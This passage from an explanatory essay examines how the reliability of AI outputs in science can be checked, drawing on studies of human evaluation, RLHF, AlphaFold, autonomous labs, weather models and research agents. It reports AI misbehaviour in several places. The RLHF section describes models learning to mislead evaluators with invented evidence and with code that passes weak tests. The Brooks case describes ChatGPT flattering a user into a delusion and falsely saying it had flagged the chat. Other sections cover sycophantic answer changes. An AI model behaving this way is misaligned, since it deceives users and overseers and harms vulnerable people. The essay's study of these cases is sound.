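| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results are less decisive. People who saw the full reasoning judged correctly just as often as those who saw arguments on both sides (60% of the time), mainly because they accepted more of the right answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53% and 47% is about six judgements.

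The idea is still promising, because someone who would never have found a mistake may be able to confirm it once an objection points it out. The two-sided explanations also led to the least misplaced trust among people who said they couldn't solve the problem. But confirming a mistake takes some knowledge, and nobody has that knowledge about codas.

### Training on human approval

What people find convincing also affects how models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the original model to score well with the reward model. If people tend to approve of convincing mistakes, this training can reward the model for making its mistakes more convincing.

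*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers compared how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs from the models before and after RLHF.

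| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. The story model learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators missed errors even though they were experienced readers and programmers. More time would probably have helped with the stories, because the answer key came from groups of three to five people who had read them without a time limit.

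Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The software cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. After they repaired the version that used chatbot users' preferences and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests on people, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

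In a response published with the critique, Wen's team stood by its claim and argued that real evaluators also lack the time to check long documents. Given the critique, the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary training, where developers can supply the missing text. They can't do so in a new domain, so people rating whale translations would be in the same position as the reward model that never saw the story, and could reward only the quality of the English. The repaired experiment suggests that the amount of harm depends on the model and on details of the training.

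Evidence from outside this experiment also suggests that people can prefer agreement to truth when they judge responses. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

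This tendency makes questioning an answer a less reliable way to check it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", although the question gave them no new information. A user who sees the answer change learns little about whether the original was wrong.

### Three weeks of reassurance

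In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from the Toronto area, asked ChatGPT an innocuous question about mathematics. Over the next three weeks he came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary theory that could break encryption and make levitation possible. Hill and Freedman (2025) report in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* that he spent nearly 300 hours in the conversation and wrote 90,000 words, and that ChatGPT wrote more than a million in reply.

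Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the theory was real, and it always reassured him. But he asked in the same conversation, and a language model's reply depends on the preceding text, which by then included hundreds of pages that treated the theory as a breakthrough. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told Hill and Freedman that chatbots in long conversations can have trouble recognising that their replies have become absurd and correcting course.

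Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analyzed the conversation and found that ChatGPT had also repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to the company (Nolan, 2025, *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延,聊天机器人开始忽悠用户*).

Brooks's health, work and family life suffered, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies to warn them. His belief ended when he turned to Google's Gemini, a chatbot that had taken no part in the previous three weeks. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks has since sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation.

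A single case can't show how often this happens, and OpenAI has changed ChatGPT since. The case is still striking because mathematical claims are among the easiest to check. A mathematician could have examined the theory, and anyone who can break a code can prove it by decoding a message. But Brooks had nothing like the proof checker that confirmed Alpöge's result, and he lacked the training to judge the theory himself.

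Gemini happened to be right, and its answer helped because it broke a run of agreement. If Brooks had believed he had deciphered the language of whales, a second chatbot's doubts would have been much weaker evidence, and no expert could have settled the disagreement between the chatbots.

### An invented disease

A false claim can also gain credibility by looking like research. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly came from using screens and caused sore eyes and pink eyelids. To see whether chatbots would filter out the false information, they described the disease in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review.

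The team made the hoax easy to detect, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in the journal Nature. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The papers thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up.

By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some people had asked about bixonimania by name, but others had asked only about discoloured eyelids. ChatGPT was still inconsistent when Nature asked later. Futurism reports that the chatbot first said bixonimania was probably made up and then, a few days later, said it was real.

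Three researchers at a medical institute in India also missed the hoax and cited the preprints as genuine in a paper for the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, which retracted it after the hoax came to light, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The article also quotes a researcher named Omar, who said that models hallucinate more when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor had written it. The format of a medical paper may therefore mislead models as well as people.

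The chatbots took bixonimania from false sources, so it was not a hallucination in the strict sense. However, they made the error harder to notice. Copilot soberly described a rare condition and left out clues to the hoax, such as the preprints' reference to the Starship Enterprise.

Nobody counted how many researchers came across the preprints and recognised the joke, so the case doesn't show how often people are fooled. Readers could detect the hoax without medical expertise by looking at the source. The same check is possible wherever an AI output repeats something a person wrote, but not when the output has no source, as with the first translation of a whale's coda.

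### Learning which adviser to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which systems to believe. Students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often students switched.

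In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the second, they didn't.

| Adviser's first four answers | Switched, students told the right answers | Switched, students not told |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students trusted an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had always been right, unless they were shown the right answers. When they saw the answers, they learned to trust the inaccurate adviser less, but most still switched to its answer.

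The fifth question had been the one each student felt least sure about, which made persuasion easier. In a third experiment, with 420 students, it was instead a question they had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the model argued for the wrong answer. The model persuaded 42% of those who had a conversation with it and 17% of those who saw the answer without an argument. Among students who had conversations and learned the right answers, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67%, and one with a record of errors persuaded 21%. Among those who had conversations but did not learn the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

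Learning the right answers thus protected people from a bad adviser but made them more likely to follow a usually reliable one when it was wrong. Two thirds of the students with a reliable adviser gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. A scientist who has seen a model succeed many times on familiar problems may be in a similar position when she moves to unfamiliar ones.

More encouragingly, students were better at resisting false arguments on questions where they had been confident. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, it persuaded students who disagreed with it 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong (first two experiments combined). On the questions students were least sure about, it was no more persuasive when right than when wrong. People seem to need some knowledge of a subject to benefit from a good argument. People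 who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking also resisted persuasion best. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

Earlier experiments had found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without learning the right answers. In one, participants estimated the dates of historical events, and they could have recognized an adviser as ignorant if he dated the signing of the American constitution to 1450. Jones and colleagues suggest that a choice between two answers reveals less about what an adviser knows, and that a fluent argument can make even an implausible answer seem reasonable.

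All the questions had known answers, but the students who never learned the answers were in much the same position as someone using AI in a new domain. The main difference is that the researchers had told the model to be persuasive whether or not its answer was true. An ordinary model has no such instruction, so its mistakes may be less persuasive, but they may also be mixed with correct answers in a way that makes them harder to notice.

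### Research ideas before and after testing

Experts sometimes have to judge AI outputs before anybody could know the right answer. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) studied this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, using proposals for new ways of instructing language models. They asked 49 researchers to write one idea each and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. To hide where the ideas came from, they used a language model to give them all the same style. In 298 reviews, 79 experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

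In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher worked on one idea for an average of 103 hours, without knowing its source, and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
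|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

After testing, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas then had higher average scores, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

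The first reviewers had often assumed that a proposed method would work. One said that the outcome was hard to predict and that a successful experiment would make a solid paper. The later reviewers could see that some methods hardly improved on simpler ones, needed too much computing or lacked a proper comparison. Part of the drop came from changes made during the work. Six AI ideas had included human evaluation, which the researchers carrying them out replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

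The AI ideas also lost a point for novelty, which is odd because testing an idea doesn't make it less new. Most of the second panel had not been on the first, and they read finished papers instead of proposals, so some of the change may reflect what they were reading. But both kinds of idea went through the same process, and only the AI ideas scored lower for novelty.

The first reviewers were experienced in the field but could not tell which ideas would hold up. Their scores mostly correlated only weakly with the second panel's, and the AI ideas they found most exciting tended to excite the second panel less. The AI ideas concerned one narrow kind of research and came from a 2024 model, so current models might do better. The reviewers' difficulty is more general, because a proposal can describe a good experiment without containing any evidence of how it will turn out.

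Carrying out the ideas provided that evidence, but the 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work, even though the experiments were cheap and needed only a computer and a few months.

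## The record of AI systems in laboratory and field science

In the natural sciences, measurements eventually show whether many AI outputs were right. Laboratories have measured protein shapes that AlphaFold had already predicted, and weather forecasters learn each day how accurate yesterday's forecast was. This record is strongest when the AI system was not involved in the measurement, which has not always been the case.

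### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold's confidence score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each amino acid in a protein. It is the network's estimate of another score, the LDDT, which researchers can calculate once they have measured the structure. They take an amino acid's distances to its neighbours and find the share that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Then

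LDDT = 100 × (s₀.₅ + s₁ + s₂ + s₄) / 4

where each s is the share within that tolerance. If the shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, the LDDT is about 84.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank between December 2021 and May 2022, after the model's training. As a baseline, they also compared pairs of laboratory structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

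| Confidence score | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of one protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Errors grow steadily as the score falls, so the score is informative. The 10% in the first row doesn't show that the score is badly calibrated, because the score concerns distances between neighbours and the table concerns positions in the whole protein. A prediction can be accurate in every neighbourhood and still be slightly bent along its length, or have two well-predicted halves joined at the wrong angle. When the researchers corrected for such distortions, the median difference between prediction and measurement fell from 1.0 Å to 0.4 Å, about the same as the difference between two crystals after the same correction.

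Some of the remaining errors matter a great deal for drug design. Side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from the protein's backbone, often touch other molecules. Of the side chains with scores of at least 70, 20% pointed a different way from the laboratory structure, and 7% clearly contradicted the X-ray data. When two crystals were compared, the figures were 6% and 2%. Amino acids that biologists had singled out in their papers on these proteins were wrong as often as the rest.

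The predictions fitted the X-ray data much less well than the laboratory structures did, but they looked slightly more plausible. Only 0.2% of their side chains had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the laboratory structures. Checking the structures against the rules of chemistry would therefore have favoured the predictions, even though they were less accurate.

The sample was also easier than the proteins people might ask about. In the sample, 86% of amino acids scored above 90. Across all human proteins, 36% score above 90 and 42% score below 70. If the error rates in the table held for human proteins, the share of amino acids off by more than 2 Å would rise from about 13% to about 42%. This estimate is only illustrative, because many low-scoring regions have no single correct shape to compare a prediction with.

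### Invented structure in disordered regions

Disordered regions, the stretches of protein that keep moving instead of folding into a fixed shape, make up 30% to 40% of human proteins, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model, and it can remove real disorder along with the noise, which leaves a neat structure that doesn't exist. The review *AlphaFold 3* adds that biologists could recognise disordered regions in AlphaFold 2's output by their distinctive appearance, but that AlphaFold 3's false structures are harder to spot by eye.

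They can often be recognized by their confidence score, which tends to fall well below 50 in these regions. *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly* reports that the developers also reduced the problem through further training on disordered proteins. They did not eliminate it, and in some cases AlphaFold 3 still predicts order for 22% of disordered amino acids. *The Disordome Paradigm* describes a preprint that found prediction errors for a fifth to a third of the amino acids in disordered proteins, including some predicted to be disordered that are in fact ordered.

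AlphaFold 2 also predicts structure where there is none. *Fold or flop* examined its predictions for 273 proteins with experimentally confirmed disordered regions. In some groups of predictions, the model placed up to 80% of the disordered amino acids in regular structures, mostly long helices. Standard quality measures did not distinguish these false structures from real ones, but a measure of how closely the amino acids were packed did. Scoring such cases requires some caution because some disordered regions fold when they bind to another molecule, so a helix that is wrong for the protein alone may be correct for its bound form.

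Predictions have also helped biologists measure structures. X-ray crystallography records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays but loses the phases, which are also needed to reconstruct the molecule. Biologists can recover the phases by starting from a similar structure, if they have one. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have served as this starting point even where every model derived from known structures had failed. Biologists then refine the prediction against the X-ray data, which can show where it was wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues therefore recommend treating predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

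### The A-Lab's new materials

In 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted that the compounds would be stable, software proposed recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders.

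To identify what it had made, the laboratory then directed X-rays at each powder and recorded the angles at which they scattered, which differ between crystals. Nobody had measured scattering patterns for the new compounds, so the team simulated them from the predicted structures. A machine-learning model proposed which crystals were in the powder, and an automated fitting program estimated how much of each there was. An attempt counted as a success if the target compound made up more than half of the sample.

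Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Many of the automated fits to the X-ray data were poor. The predictions also gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, although similar elements often share positions at random. For example, a calculation might predict a new compound in which two metals alternate, when chemists already know a material in which the same metals are randomly mixed. The two have nearly the same X-ray pattern, but the alternating version produces a few extra, often faint, peaks. If those peaks are missing, the powder is probably the known material, even if the pattern simulated for the new compound fits most of the data.

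Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that a person could produce better fits and that the team had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The critics questioned whether the products were new and whether the evidence identified them. The robots did make the powders, and the criticism doesn't mean that every synthesis failed.

The same difficulty came up with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystal structures. In 2025 its developers announced that they had made one of its designs, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Later that year, Mikkel Juelsholt argued in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the material was a disordered compound that chemists had described in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data. A laboratory had made a real material with roughly the intended stiffness, but that didn't show that MatterGen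 had found a new one.

### Outputs as hypotheses and outputs as evidence

The A-Lab used software both to choose what to make and to judge what it had made. The computational biologist Thomas Burger considers these two roles very different. In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (2026), he distinguishes an output that gives scientists a hypothesis to test from one that becomes part of the data on which they base their conclusions. Omics is the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules.

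If a model suggests a drug that doesn't work, the laboratory wastes some time and money. Burger compares this to following a mistaken human hunch. The model may also discard a drug that would have worked, but other screening methods carry that risk too. A drug the model suggests still has to pass the usual tests, as in Duede's argument for using models only to find ideas.

A false output used as data doesn't face such a test, because researchers treat it as evidence and may use it to judge other claims. An expert who would notice a sixth finger in a picture has little chance of noticing one altered protein level in an omics profile, which measures thousands of molecules. The false value may also be only a small part of an average or a statistical test, so no one looks at it alone. Burger told Öz (2026), in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, that the usual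 danger is real data that a model has distorted somewhere in a long chain of processing. Repeating the analysis would repeat the distortion, and repeating the experiment might not help if the laboratory put the new data through the same model.

Burger proposes judging each use by whether, in the worst case, an undetected hallucination could lead to a false discovery. He lists ten uses he considers relatively safe. Some put generated data into the analysis, for example as a comparison group of healthy patients. He argues that hallucinations would usually make this group more varied, so researchers would miss real effects rather than find false ones.

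Errors in generated patient data can hide a real effect or exaggerate a weak one, depending on whether the data vary too much or too little. Suppose a gene's activity in healthy patients averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and a sick patient has a reading of 120, which is two standard deviations above average and only mildly unusual. If the generated patients have a standard deviation of 20, the reading looks ordinary and researchers may overlook a real effect, as Burger expects. But if the generated patients are too similar, with a standard deviation of 5, the same reading is four standard deviations above average and looks like a discovery. Burger assumes that the generated data are not obviously biased, but in a new area researchers may lack the real measurements to check this.

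When software analyses data as evidence, its work can still be checked. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude analysed a chemical sample using data from a laboratory instrument whose file format had no public documentation. It first tested its reading of the file by reproducing the totals the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude estimated the sample's purity at 96.4%, while the laboratory's own estimate was 96.33%. In a second analysis, Claude initially reported that four peaks had disappeared after a chemical treatment, then checked and found that only two had. In both cases, the raw data contained information that could expose a mistake.

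### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists want to know how switching genes on or off affects a cell, but there are too many combinations of genes to test them all. Several groups have trained large models on measurements from millions of cells to predict the effects. If these predictions were accurate enough, they could replace some experiments, which would put them in Burger's riskier category.

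Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. One test used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the other half. They compared the models with a rule that needs no training on pairs:

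change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

If activating gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and activating gene B lowers it by 1, the rule predicts that activating both will raise it by 1. Because the rule only adds the separate effects, it can't predict when two genes will have an unexpected effect together, which is what biologists most want to find. Every deep-learning model still made larger errors than the rule. The models were also no better at finding unexpected combinations than a baseline that always predicted no change. In tests on single genes absent from the training data, none of the models consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average of the training examples.

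Developers had published favourable scores for several of these models. But most genes barely respond to any one change, so a model that describes an ordinary cell is nearly right about thousands of genes and can score well even if it is wrong about the few that matter. If no one had compared the models with the simple rule, their results would have looked like evidence that they had learned how genes interact.

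The dispute has since turned to how predictions should be scored. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues (2025) argued that common measures can't reliably distinguish an excellent prediction from the average of all the training examples. They found that deep-learning models did beat such averages on measures that gave more weight to the genes that respond. This partly reverses the earlier result, but an average is a weaker baseline than the additive rule. Both groups had real measurements to score against, but they still reached different conclusions because they disagreed about which errors should count.

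### Ordinary and unprecedented weather

Weather models have the fullest record in this section. Every forecast is scored within days, against new weather that no one selected as a test case. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) trained GenCast, Rathkopf's case study, on weather up to 2018 and tested it on 2019. They reported in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* that it was more accurate than the leading physics-based system on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. In separate tests, it was better at predicting extreme weather and the tracks of tropical cyclones.

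This is strong evidence for weather of the kinds that appear in the training data. Average scores are much weaker evidence of how a model will handle an event that has never happened before. Suppose one model's wind forecasts are off by 2 metres per second on 364 days of the year and by 30 on the day of a record storm, while another's are off by 2.2 every day. The first model has the better average, 2.08, but it would be less reliable in the storm.

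In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, then had it forecast category 5 storms. It predicted storms that were much too weak. The forecasts showed ordinary cyclones, so someone without the later measurements could not have told from them that the real storms would be far stronger.

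In a second version of the experiment, the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data. The model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A model may therefore be able to forecast an event that is unprecedented in one place if something similar has happened in another. The researchers tested only one type of model, and newer ones might do better.

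AI weather models show a similar weakness on real record-breaking events. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared leading AI models with a physics-based one on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to underestimate how extreme the events were, and for heat the error grew with the margin by which the old record was broken. The physics-based model did better on these events. It also makes mistakes, but its equations for the motion of air don't depend on similar weather having been observed before.

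Climate projections extend further beyond the available data than weather forecasts do, and they can't be checked against observations each day. *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024) describes NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with machine learning. The paper acknowledges that NeuralGCM doesn't extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The model forecasts next week's weather well, but that is weak evidence that it can project the climate of a much warmer planet.

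### An audit of Kosmos

Kosmos, a system built by Edison Scientific, produces whole research reports, unlike protein and weather models, which produce one type of output. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and its agents spend up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. In an average run, they read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in the final report cites a paper or a piece of code.

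Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and had scientists check them. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Kind of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
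| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |

The overall figure of 79.4% is therefore an average of two fairly reliable kinds of statement and a much less reliable one. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even so, these statements about what the results mean were the least reliable, and they are the ones for which a reader would most want to use such a system. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and evaluators noted that it made overly strong claims.

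One of Kosmos's successes combined a sound analysis with a claim that went too far. Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice whose body temperature had dropped, a state that protects the brain from injury. It concluded that the brain cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. The scientists who collected the data had reached the same conclusion in work that was then unpublished, and Kosmos's numbers for the 15 most important chemicals matched theirs almost perfectly. Kosmos also ruled out the alternative that the cells were making new building blocks. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, so they couldn't show how fast the cells were making it. The close match is also weaker support for the recycling conclusion than it seems, because both analyses used the same measurements.

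Kosmos also proposed that certain neurons become vulnerable with age because they lose proteins called flippases, which help to hide a signal that attracts the brain's immune cells. The team had independent data from another research group, which showed the same pattern, although more weakly. Data from people with early Alzheimer's disease showed it too. This is good evidence for the pattern, but nobody had yet shown in an experiment that losing flippases causes the immune cells to remove the neurons.

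Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one full run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research, but they then had to work out which parts to believe. An average report contains three or four discovery narratives with 25 claims each. At the error rate found in the audit, about five claims in each narrative would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated way to judge reliably whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

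### What 950 Claude agents found

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had made a discovery in molecular biology. Earlier that year the company had opened its own biology laboratory, where human scientists carry out the experiments. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* how Claude agents searched a collection of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

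The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). One was a family of enzymes in very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Anthropic named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and compared it to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that also has DNA repeats and that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

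Some claims in the announcement have stronger evidence than others. Anyone with the DNA sequences can check that the repeats exist. Laboratory work showed that bacteria infected with such a virus produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats, and that this RNA appears as separate units. Yoon and colleagues say this suggests that a set of different RNAs directs the enzyme, but that is still a hypothesis. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that the system's function is unknown. ART resembles CRISPR in how its DNA is arranged, which doesn't show that it defends anything or could edit genes.

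Yoon and colleagues also traced Claude's recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes the process less opaque than usual, but it explains only how Claude noticed the pattern, not what the pattern does in a virus.

Other biologists soon disputed the announcement, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that the system had taken 21 hours to find a pattern around an enzyme that scientists already knew. One biologist objected in a widely shared post that finding strange genes next to repeats is often the easy part. A biologist in Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

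If he is right, Anthropic's claim to have been first is weaker, but the enzymes are more likely to be worth studying because two groups identified them independently. An AI system that searches all published science can still miss unpublished work in another laboratory's notebooks. In this case, it was therefore harder to establish from a database whether the finding was new than whether it was true.

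### Counting what nobody followed up

Laboratories can't test everything, so they sensibly test what looks best, but this makes the resulting record hard to interpret. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 enzymes, of which 50 do something new. Scientists test the 20 most promising and confirm 12, a success rate of 60%. Only 38 of the other 980, or about 4%, do something new, but someone who applied the 60% rate to them would expect 588. If the scientists publish only the 12 successes, readers don't learn about the eight failures.

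The ART announcement concerns one family among 20 candidates that the agents chose from 3,500. Its partial confirmation provides almost no evidence about the other candidates, some of which may be equally interesting. To estimate how many, the laboratory would have to test a random sample of those the agents rejected. In the invented example above, a random sample of 100 from the remaining 980 would contain about four real ones, so the test would be expensive and most results would be negative.

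Selection can also exaggerate a real effect. When a system examines thousands of patterns and reports the strongest, some usually look strong partly by chance, and these tend to shrink in new data. Kosmos's flippase result was weaker in the independent dataset. Mitchener and colleagues attribute this to a different method of measuring gene activity. They may be right, but some shrinkage would be likely even with the same method.

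The same bias affects what the public hears about AI in science, because companies announce discoveries more readily than failed searches. Fang, Li and colleagues note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Anecdotes leave out most of the errors, so we can't use them to estimate the ratio of discoveries to errors.

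Anthropic avoided much of this problem in its August 2026 protein-design experiment by counting every design. Claude used specialist software to design small proteins that would attach to 15 target proteins, and two outside companies made and tested them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) attached to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one successful design. For one target, RBX1, the success rate was 40% in the best set-up, compared with 3.7% among entrants in an earlier competition. For another, maltose-binding protein, all 90 designs failed.

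These results are among the clearest successes of AI in biology, because the system made predictions about molecules that had never existed and other people measured the results. Most of the targets were well-studied benchmarks, so the success rate may be lower for less familiar proteins. Anthropic also left out a sixteenth target because its protein clumped together and the measurements were inconclusive. The company puts the usual success rate in such projects at 10% to 15%, based on a public database of designs. That figure may be too high if researchers submit successes more often than failures.

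## Case reports from theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists often study questions that no experiment can yet answer, so they have to judge an AI system's formula or theory by other means. In 2025 and 2026, several of them publicly described how they did this.

A single case can refute a general claim, such as the claim that peer review catches every AI error. It can also show how a mistake got past people and what exposed it. It can't show how often this happens, and famous cases are a poor sample. OpenAI or its executives promoted three of the first four results below, and Anthropic published the account of the other. Errors in papers that nobody promotes are less likely to attract a critic.

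### A criterion proposed by GPT-5

In 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in the peer-reviewed journal Physics Letters B whose main idea came from OpenAI's model GPT-5. Hsu explains in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he had been testing several models by asking them about a paper he wrote in 2014. GPT-5 summarised it perfectly, then suggested a new way to approach the same problem.

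The problem concerns the Hamiltonian, the rule that determines how a quantum system changes over time. In standard quantum mechanics this rule does not depend on the system's state, which makes the theory linear. In the 1980s Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear theories, in which the rule does depend on the state. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that such theories would allow signals to travel faster than light, which relativity forbids. In 2021 Kaplan and Rajendran proposed a nonlinear theory designed to avoid this. Hsu's paper offered a criterion for deciding which nonlinear theories conflict with relativity.

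The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri explains the idea in *AI's First Physics Paper*. Relativity has no universal "now", so physicists can divide spacetime into successive moments in many different ways, and a sound theory must give the same results for all of them. Suppose a physicist moves "now" forward slightly in Paris and then near a distant star. She should get the same result if she starts with the star. In a linear theory, this requires

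H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x) = 0

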